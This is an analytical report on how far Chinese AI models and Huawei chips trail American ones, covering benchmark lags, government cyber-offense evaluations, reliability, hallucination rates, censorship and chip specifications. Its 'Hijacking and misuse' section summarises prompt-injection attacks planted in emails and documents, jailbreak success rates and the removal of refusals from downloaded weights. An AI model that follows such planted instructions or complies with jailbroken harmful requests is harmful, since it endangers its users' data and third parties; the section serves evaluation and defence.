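The strongest support for the government's eight-month estimate comes from outside the government. Epoch AI puts V4 Pro's lag at eight and a half months, based on a larger set of benchmarks. The two estimates probably share some public tests, but Epoch has no export policy to defend. ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests with a large gap, comes from a private foundation. Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate for V4 Pro, and the two months implied by DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks is much too short.

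CAISI's results are less useful for tracking the lag over time. It found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about level with the six-month-old GPT-5.2. That is a shorter lag than the eight months in its earlier evaluation, but CAISI had since dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark, so the new mix of tests could explain some of the change.

### Hacking tests of Chinese open-weight models

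The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can attack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), published in July, compares V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with older closed models. One part used 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises a non-specialist could do to problems for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

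GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro both did worse on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in cyber, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

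AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together a week after its launch. It scored far below the leading American models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

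| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 76% | 24% |
| ExploitBench, tasks completed to the highest level | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the American average of 76% and GLM-5.2's zero. K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so six or seven times. The testers called their results preliminary and based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found K3 strong on short, well-defined tasks.

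The 44-point score gap probably didn't reflect a very long lag. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) points out that the leading American models are unnamed, but CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, finished two weeks earlier, gives ExploitBench scores for named models, including 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. The two sets of results aren't perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other. Still, K3 was only about six points below Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old when K3 came out. American models had passed K3's level by April, so its lag on this test was about three months or more. Most of the 44 points came from the American models' rapid improvement since then.

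The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which normally block many hacking requests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The scores therefore compare what the developers can build. An ordinary user might get more help with these tasks from K3 than from the American models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the distillation theory

The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why K3 did so well on general benchmarks and so badly on these. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little hacking, and a model trained on them would be better at programming than at hacking. The US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint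 November report, concluding that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

Moonshot's next model makes the theory less convincing as a general account of Chinese weakness. According to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, an American model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 because of its hacking ability. Moonshot reached the same level within five months. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, but the model evidently kept a lot of hacking ability, and it did not refuse any of AISI's tasks.

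K3's weakness at hacking did not last. If it came from gaps in what K3 could copy from Claude, Moonshot took about three months to find another way to fill them. K3.1 Pro's extra post-training could plausibly have improved its hacking along with everything else. Distillation may still explain some of K3's pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

The match with Mythos 5 is based on few attempts. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3.1 Pro completed the first range in three runs out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the result cannot show which model is better. On a harder version of the range, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. None of the networks had active defenders.

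Neither model could complete AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed. Open-weight models had become much better at hacking since July, but so had frontier models, and AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier models in 2027.

### Where the gap is small and where it is large

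The gap is smallest in contest mathematics, and it has been small for some time. In CAISI's December 2025 results, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on the SMT problems and GPT-5 scored 92%. But all five models in the GLM-5.2 assessment scored at least 95% on all three contests, so a real difference in mathematical ability would barely show in the scores. Chinese models have caught up in high-school contest mathematics, but K3's weaker results on FrontierMath give less reason to think they have caught up in research mathematics.

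The gap on science questions is also fairly small. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on FrontierScience and Mythos Preview scored 83%, each with a margin of error of about three points. The gap on SWE-Bench, which tests software repairs, had become moderate by July, when GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. The gaps are large on abstract puzzles, hacking and the longer programming work in PortBench.

The gap in hacking looks much less unusual when measured in months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model in cyber and a six-month-old model overall, so its lag was shorter in cyber even though the score gap was largest there. A few months' lag can produce a large score gap when the leading models are improving quickly, and AISI described the advances made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April as among the largest it had seen in cyber.

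GLM-5.2 was probably furthest behind on PortBench, by both measures. It scored 18 points lower than the already four-month-old Opus 4.6, which had matched it in cyber. GLM-5.2 also did no better than V4 Pro had in April, although CAISI rated GLM-5.2 the stronger model overall.

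## How the models perform in everyday use

Besides scoring well on tests, a language model used in a company's product has to give correct and consistent results on real work, resist misuse and manipulation, answer quickly, and be available when customers want it. Together these make up its production quality.

Suppose two models each solve 60% of the tasks in a 100-task benchmark. Model A solves the same 60 every time, while model B has a 60% chance on each task. If a company runs every task five times, A will get 60 of them right in all five runs and B only about eight. But if the company can check results automatically, as programmers do with tests, it can retry until one passes. B will then solve about 99 tasks within five attempts, and A will still solve 60. The models could also differ in ways that the benchmark doesn't measure. One might report that it can't do a task, while the other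 makes up an answer. One might follow a malicious instruction hidden in an email. One might take two minutes to reply and the other twenty, or a model's provider might turn customers away at busy times.

### Long coding and office tasks

By the summer of 2026, Chinese models could do a lot of useful work. Cloutier and colleagues wrote that no one had used DeepSeek-R1 for anything economically valuable, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic had built its business on.

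Measurements of K3 support this. GDPval-AA rates models on office tasks from 44 occupations, using blind comparisons of the finished work. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K3 at 1,668, above Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,600 but below Claude Fable 5 at 1,760. The 92-point gap means Fable 5 should win about 63 out of 100 comparisons with K3. By October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 20 points behind the top-rated model, Claude Opus 5.5, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At that gap, Opus 5.5 should win about 53 out of 100.

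K3 also came first on AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine work across several business programs, but it scored only 53%, which is the share of each task's objectives it completed without breaking the rules. At that level, checking the results matters more than choosing between a Chinese and an American model.

K3 was slow on longer jobs. In AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 took an average of 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. It needed 83 turns (a turn is one round of acting and reading the result), compared with 54 for the earlier Kimi K2.6. Turns are only a rough guide to how often a model retries, because they also include ordinary steps. Some of the delay came from Moonshot's slow servers, which a faster host could fix. Some came from the number of steps and the amount K3 wrote, which a host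 could do little about. The delay matters to a programmer waiting for the result, but hardly at all for a job that runs overnight.

Kimi reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The test has 66 tasks, so the gap to Opus 5.5 is less than half a task. Artificial Analysis confirmed Kimi's claim when it ran the same test and got 67% for K3.1 Pro, which 字母榜 says was the highest score the firm had recorded.

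Very long documents were a clearer weakness, at least for DeepSeek. Mozilla reports a test in which a model has to find several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%, so a model that accepts a million tokens may still miss much of what is in them.

The evidence from companies is weaker. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), Dheeraj Pandey, chief executive of the software company DevRev, said that open-weight and frontier models were almost equally accurate on enterprise tasks. He was referring to a benchmark that DevRev created, and to open-weight models in general. Praise on social media is weaker evidence still. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that allegations about paid influencers accompanied the launch of K3.1 Pro.

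### Guessing when the model does not know

Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher if it always guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that this encourages overconfidence. Their test of factual knowledge gives a point for each correct answer, takes one away for each wrong answer and gives nothing when the model declines. It also reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. If a model answers $A$ per cent of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of $h$, its net score is

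$$S = A - h(100 - A)$$

A higher hallucination rate does not necessarily mean a model is less trustworthy. The rate rose from 39% for Kimi K2.6 to 51% for K3, but K3 also knew more, so it had fewer questions left to guess on. The formula for the rate can be used to work out what four models did with every 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 |
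| Kimi K3 | 46 | 28 | 26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | 26 | 41 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 23 | 19 | 58 |

K3 gave 13 more correct answers per 100 questions than K2.6 and only about two more wrong ones, so a user could trust its answers more than K2.6's. It answered about as many questions correctly as Opus 4.7 but gave more wrong answers.

The hallucination rates behind the table do not show that Chinese models in general guess more than Western ones. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found similar rates for Kimi K2.6 (39%), Opus 4.7 (36%) and MiniMax-M2.7 (34%), while the 25% rate of Xiaomi's MiMo was then the third lowest of any model it had tested. The Chinese models had lower net scores mainly because they knew less. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K2.6 a net score of +6 and MiMo +4, compared with +20 for GPT-5.5, +26 for Opus 4.7 and +33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro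 was worse on both counts, and its net score of −10 means that it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Artificial Analysis removed many of the easier questions in October, so newer scores are not comparable with these. On the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67. That implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of more than half, so even the model with the most correct answers usually guesses when it lacks the answer. Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

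Moonshot reports that in its own test, 8.3% of K3.1 Pro's claims were false, down from 23.4% for K3. According to 字母榜, the company asked questions designed to provoke mistakes, split the answers into individual claims and counted the false ones. This measure differs from the hallucination rate, and a model can improve on it by making fewer risky claims as well as by knowing more.

### Hijacking and misuse

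Attackers can plant instructions in emails or websites that an AI agent reads. If the agent follows them, for instance by sending the attacker its user's passwords, it has been hijacked. In a jailbreak, the user instead words a harmful request so that the model won't refuse it.

DeepSeek's models were very vulnerable to malicious instructions and jailbreaks in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

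Those figures no longer describe Chinese models in general. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks delivered through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. It then used software that kept generating new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak.

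GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did, and it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software. CAISI suggests that the model's safeguards depend on a request sounding malicious. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have the same weakness, because it refused none of the British government's hacking tasks but did fairly well on a test of openly harmful requests.

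That test came from Arena, the model-voting website, in December. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena took 735 harmful requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models running as agents on an isolated system. K3.1 Pro carried out the request in 8.4% of runs, the second-lowest rate after the American Inkling 2 Small's 3.6%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash did so in 44.2% of runs, so Chinese developers differ a great deal. Arena tested no closed models, so its results can't show how any of these compare with Claude or GPT.

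Repeating a request helped the attacker, as M3.1 Flash complied with 68.3% of requests at least once in five attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 44.2% chance of success, the figure would have been about 95%, so the model reliably refused some requests.

Comparisons between open and closed models also depend on whether the tester includes safety filters. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' outer filters and the open-weight models without added filters, as a buyer would first receive them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) makes the same choice for its safety index. A company could narrow the gap by adding its own filters. An attacker with a copy of the weights can remove the model's refusals altogether, which no prompt-based test measures.

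Buyers often have to do their own testing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models nine Chinese companies have released since 2021, and that only nine of the models had results by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and a count going back to 2021 is not a good guide to how they treat their current flagship models.

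### Political censorship

In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. Censorship can depend heavily on the language of the question. CAISI found in December 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, the same share as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since the DeepSeek evaluation, so the two sets of results don't show a trend.

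CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 for censorship, so it is hard to say whether the models of 2026 differ from earlier ones. Censorship is a small problem for a company that uses a model to write code, but a much more serious one for a news or education service, especially one with Chinese-speaking users.

### Speed and rationing

A shortage of chips can make a service slower even if the model doesn't change. Each time a chip reads the model's weights from memory, it can use them to generate text for several users at once. Adding users increases the total amount of text the chip produces, but each user's text arrives more slowly. A company with too few chips can therefore serve more users on each chip and accept slower answers, or it can limit requests, cap subscriptions or raise prices.

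In November 2025, Moonshot sold access to Kimi K2 Thinking at two speeds. Artificial Analysis (2025) measured about eight tokens per second on the standard service and about 50 on the "turbo" service, which cost roughly three times as much to run through the same tests. At those speeds, a 10,000-token answer would have taken about 21 minutes on the standard service and a little over three on turbo. The slow service is consistent with a chip shortage at Moonshot but doesn't prove there was one, because a company with plenty of chips might also sell a slow, cheap option.

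Moonshot's service has since become much faster. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the model at 77 tokens per second, just below the average of 81 for comparable models, and Moonshot sells a "Highspeed" version that it says is two to three times faster. DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August 2026, according to Mozilla. Whatever the motive, higher prices discourage use, so they can ration scarce chips as effectively as a cap on usage.

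American services have outages and usage limits too. Cloutier and colleagues mention that competition in the summer of 2026 had led providers to hand out "usage resets", which renew subscribers' allowances early and would be pointless without limits. However, an American or European host can run an open-weight Chinese model on Nvidia chips, so a shortage in China affects only the developer's own service. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max lacks this advantage because it is closed.

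### Why the same weights perform differently at different hosts

Another problem with having many hosts is that they don't all run a model equally well. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported that the scores of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on one mathematics contest varied surprisingly from host to host. The problem affects American open-weight models as much as Chinese ones.

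In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing hosts systematically. It runs the official weights on its own servers as a reference, following the developer's instructions, and gives the same tests to each commercial host. On a set of very hard questions, some hosts of GLM-5.2 scored half as high as the reference or lower. They had set a low limit on how much the model could write, which cut it off before it finished reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it.

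Hosts can also lose accuracy through quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. Some also make mistakes when passing the model's commands to outside software. Such mistakes cut some hosts' scores for gpt-oss-120b on a test of tool use from 37% to 22%. A customer might easily blame the model for these failures. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* warns that hosts can change their settings at any time, so a result applies only to the date of the test.

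### Running a model on one's own hardware

Buyers can avoid slow services and careless hosts by downloading the weights and running the model themselves. Their data then stays on their own computers, and no supplier can change the model, slow it down or withdraw it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* is available for download under the company's own licence. For its reference tests, Artificial Analysis ran Kimi K3 on eight Nvidia B300 chips and GLM-5.3 on eight B200s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for K3, but the test probably used fewer because it didn't need to serve many users at once.

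Controlling a model means more work for the buyer, who has to install updates, add safety filters and keep enough spare chips for busy periods. Mozilla found in a developer survey that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and attributes this to poor tools rather than weak models. The developers' answers mostly support that explanation, although they cover open models from every country. The most common complaints were computing costs (27%), security or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%), while 17% said the models did not perform well enough.

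## How Chinese chips compare with Nvidia's, one for one

Artificial Analysis ran Kimi K3 on eight Nvidia B300 chips. A buyer would need 16 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs to match their memory, and 54 to match their peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic. Answering users at the same rate would take about 24 to 40, and training a model at the same rate would take 64 to 80. The first two numbers follow from published specifications. The other two are estimates based on an engineering model in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), an article for the newsletter Tech Buzz China.

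### Specifications on paper

Chipmakers state a chip's speed in PFLOPS, or quadrillions of arithmetic operations per second. The speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. The FP8 format uses eight bits and FP4 uses four, so a chip can do more operations per second in FP4, but with less precision.

| | Nvidia H100 | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
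| First available | 2022 | early 2026 | late 2026 | 2025 |
| FP4 speed (PFLOPS) | no FP4 support | 2 | 2 | 13.5 |
| FP8 speed (PFLOPS) | 2 | 1 | 1 | about 5 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 128 | 144 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |

Epoch AI bases its estimate of a four-year lag on FP8 performance. In that format, Huawei's best chip of 2026, the 950DT, is only half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The 950DT does have more memory than the H100 and reads it slightly faster. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT in FP4 and about five times as fast in FP8, and it has twice the memory capacity and bandwidth.

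Huawei also lists a 96 GB version of the 950DT, and Epoch AI assumes that the chips shipped in 2026 are this version. If so, the gap in memory size is three to one for now.

Cunningham estimates that Huawei's newest Ascend chips, the 950 series, are weaker than its older 910C in higher-precision arithmetic, with one Nvidia Blackwell chip worth about three 910Cs but four and a half to five 950s. The 910C has much larger logic dies, and Huawei designed the 950 for the low-precision formats that developers increasingly use.

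### Why the gap is smaller in inference and larger in training

When running DeepSeek V4-Pro, the speed gap between a 950DT and a B300 can be fivefold in reading the prompt and twofold in the other stage of inference. Reading a prompt takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so a 10,000-token prompt needs about one quadrillion operations. At full theoretical speed in FP8, a 950DT would take one second and a B300 a fifth of a second.

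Memory speed limits how fast the model writes its answer, because a chip must read the active parameters for each new token. At four bits each, these take up about 25 GB, which a 950DT reads in about six milliseconds and a B300 in about three. In practice, many chips share a model and serve many users at once, which makes calculation speed matter more. The performance ratio between the two chips for a whole service should therefore fall between two and five.

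In Cunningham's model, one GB300 (the B300 as sold in Nvidia's rack systems) has 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference throughput of a 950DT, at the low end of the three-to-five range. The wider range allows for different models and less favourable conditions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that 16,000 Huawei chips were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's, a ratio of four to one. Liang has practical experience with both companies' chips, but the figure comes from a leaked transcript.

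Only the Nvidia figure in this comparison was measured. On the public benchmark InferenceX, a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Ascends could theoretically process 6.9 trillion a day, or 430 million per chip, so a GB300 processes about 2.5 times as many tokens as an Ascend. Allowing for downtime and uneven demand lowers the Ascend figure to between 190 and 300 million and raises the ratio to between 3.7 and 5.7. This adjusted comparison is somewhat unfair to Huawei, because the Nvidia figure has no such allowance and the benchmark used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia's chips. A ratio of three to five is a reasonable summary, but it could change once someone tests a large 950DT system.

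Training widens the gap because it needs a great deal of arithmetic and constant communication. After each batch of text, the chips have to combine their results before they can go on, so one slow machine can hold up thousands of others. The delivered ratio is the ratio on paper multiplied by how much better Nvidia's chips are used:

$$\text{delivered ratio} = 5 \times \frac{\text{useful share of Nvidia's speed}}{\text{useful share of Huawei's speed}}$$

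Cunningham's estimate for training is eight to ten, so the fraction must be between 1.6 and 2. The model therefore assumes that an Ascend cluster wastes a larger share of its computing power, which nearly doubles the gap on paper. For Huawei's utilisation it uses 30%, which Huawei reported for a carefully tuned training run on about 6,000 Ascends. It then deducts time lost to failures and restarts, which is harder to know.

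At these rates, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for the main training run of a model like Kimi K3, while 50,000 GB300s would need about five. The Ascends could take anywhere from 33 to 146 days, but even 33 days is more than six times as long as the GB300s would need. Cunningham made these estimates in the summer of 2026, before the 950DT was due to ship, so they are forecasts based on its specifications and the behaviour of older Ascends.

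Developers' chip use fits the estimates. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but it still trains them largely on Nvidia chips.

### Transistor density and die size

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits 224 million. SMIC lacks advanced lithography machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes on older ones. This can produce dense chips, but each extra pass takes time, costs money and adds a chance of error.

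Huawei acknowledges the handicap. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech at the company's annual conference, Xu (2025) repeated an earlier warning that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time".

Density accounts for only part of the gap, though. The Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Nvidia's Blackwell has two that are close to the maximum of 850, so it has about twice as much silicon. If Rubin's dies are about as large as Blackwell's, its doubled density would give it about four times as many transistors as the 950. Yet it is about seventeen times as fast in FP4. The remaining factor of four must come from the design, including how much of the die is devoted to low-precision arithmetic, and from a higher clock speed and more power. Huawei can improve the design without better lithography, and it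 has begun to do so.

### CANN and CUDA

Software can change a chip's actual speed as much as a new hardware generation can. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one well-known inference program and 9,228 with another, while serving each user at about the same speed. A developer moving to Huawei's CANN software, which has had fewer users to find its faults and slow spots, could easily lose more performance than the chips' specifications suggest.

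Poor software can stop training altogether. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Chinese companies have since had more success. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips, and Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible. LongCat is evidence that such training is possible, but Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or what utilisation it achieved, so its efficiency is unknown.

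Huawei has tried to make switching from Nvidia easier. Earlier Ascends used a programming style incompatible with code written for Nvidia's chips. The 950 adds hardware for the style that CUDA uses, even though this takes up space on a smaller die. Huawei (2026) also says it has published all of CANN's source code and that CANN works with PyTorch and vLLM, which developers around the world use to build and run models.

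Epoch AI sees a way for CANN to catch up. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI developers pushed it to its limits and reported the problems they found. Export controls are now making Chinese developers do the same for Huawei. Many of them publish their models' designs, so they may also be more willing to share technical details with a chipmaker. But CANN will only catch up this way if they use Ascends for their hardest jobs. Blablová and Rahman expected them to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they could get them, which would deprive Huawei of the feedback it needs most.

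### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei's answer to weaker chips is to connect more of them, and its newer systems go far beyond the 384-chip one.

| System | Chips | Speed of each chip's link (TB/s) | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | second half of 2026 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | shipping |
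| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 | planned for late 2027 |

The link speeds are not all comparable. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they are sending it to. The CloudMatrix 384 can do this too, at a lower speed. The switches and cables needed to do this for 8,192 chips would be impractical, so Huawei arranges that network in levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the whole system. Data takes a short, direct path to a neighbouring chip, but to reach another group it passes through several switches and shares the connections between groups with traffic from thousands of other chips, so it takes longer and may have to queue. The 1.0 TB/s in the table is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and a distant chip may receive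 it much more slowly.

Nvidia's network has a similar weakness at a different point. When data leaves the 72-chip rack, the speed drops from 0.9 to 0.1 TB/s per chip. Huawei's network could therefore be faster on a job that needs a thousand chips, but outsiders can't tell because Huawei does not publish how much data can pass between the two halves of its system at once.

Work that divides into separate pieces suffers least from slow long-distance connections. In reinforcement learning, for instance, many copies of a model can generate practice answers independently. Running a large mixture-of-experts model also suits Huawei's design. The operator can spread the experts across hundreds of chips, so each chip holds and reads less. The chips then exchange many tiny messages, so the delay before each one starts matters more than bandwidth. Pre-training is harder because every chip must regularly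 exchange large amounts of data with the rest. Good software can keep most of that traffic between neighbouring chips. Google links up to 9,216 of its own chips in a network where a chip's position also affects communication, so this approach can work for a company with mature software.

Xu claimed in 2025 that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Rubin system Nvidia planned for 2026. That is true on paper, but the Atlas has 8,192 chips and the Rubin system has 72. One Rubin chip is therefore worth about 17 Ascend 950DTs in FP8, by Huawei's own numbers. Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super* makes the same point with floor space. Huawei needs 160 cabinets for 16 quintillion FP4 operations per second, while Nvidia gets 18 quintillion from five.

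Size brings practical problems as well. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip Blackwell racks, and Huawei's larger systems depend on tens of thousands of optical parts, which use power and can fail. In September 2026 Huawei presented a system of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips in which 5,500 optical units, mounted close to the processors, replace 40,000 conventional ones. According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), Huawei says this saves more than 550 kilowatts and keeps the system available 99.8% of the time. Huawei also said that customers had deployed over 1,000 of its 910C systems, so it has experience to build on, though those systems have 384 chips each.

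### Huawei's plans before and after September 2026

At the same conference, Huawei brought forward the release of the chips it had announced a year earlier and changed their specifications. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the new specifications.

| Chip | Plan of September 2025 | Plan of September 2026 | Memory bandwidth in the new plan (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
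| Ascend 960DT | late 2027: 2 PFLOPS in FP8, 4 in FP4 | early 2027: 2 in FP8, 4 in FP4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | as above (a single Ascend 960) | third quarter of 2027: 2 in FP8, 8 in FP4 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | late 2028: 4 in FP8, 8 in FP4 | 2028: 3.6 in FP8, 14 in FP4 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | not announced | 2029: 7.2 in FP8, 28 in FP4 | 38.4 |

Almost all the extra speed is in FP4. The Ascend 970's target in that format rose from 8 PFLOPS to 14, but its FP8 target fell slightly. The 960DT, the training version, has the same calculating speed as before but arrives three quarters earlier. Since DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, the new plan should help Chinese developers more with running models than with training them, unless they can move their training to FP4.

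Epoch AI's full report, which projects that Huawei will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, uses Huawei's older plan, in which speed doubles with each generation. Some of its comparisons are therefore out of date. It projected that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra would be 9 to 18 times as fast in FP4 as the Ascend 960, the Huawei chip it would compete with in 2028. Rubin Ultra would be only about 2.6 to 5 times as fast as an Ascend 970 with 14 PFLOPS, though that comparison applies only if the 970 arrives early enough in 2028.

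A week after Huawei's announcement, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarised the report for Epoch AI, taking the new plan into account. They note that the plan aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, which is the increase in FP4 performance from the 950 to the 970. They still expect Huawei to be around four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

Whether four years is right depends on the specification. If Huawei keeps to the new dates, its chips will reach earlier Nvidia levels as follows:

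- In FP8, the 960DT will match the H100 in early 2027, more than four years after the H100 appeared.
- In FP4, the 970 will pass the B300 in 2028, about three years after the B300.
- In memory bandwidth, the 960DT will pass Nvidia's first Blackwell chips in early 2027, a little over two years after they arrived.

Four years is therefore a fair estimate for training and probably too long for some kinds of inference. But the shortest of these lags depends on the least certain part of Huawei's plan, which needs China's memory makers to improve quickly when they are about two generations behind. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, cautions that some of the new figures have yet to be confirmed by a datasheet.

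Doubling FP8 speed with the 960 will also be difficult, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to make it with the same SMIC process as the 950. Epoch AI expects the 970's process to increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the improvement will have to come from larger dies, more dies in each package and better design. Huawei can do all of these, but large, complicated packages are harder to make without faults.

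Nvidia's plans are uncertain too. Its larger Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly slipped to 2028, and a memory shortage may force it to reduce the chip's specifications. Huawei would gain ground if that happened, but a worldwide memory shortage could also make Huawei's own targets harder to meet.

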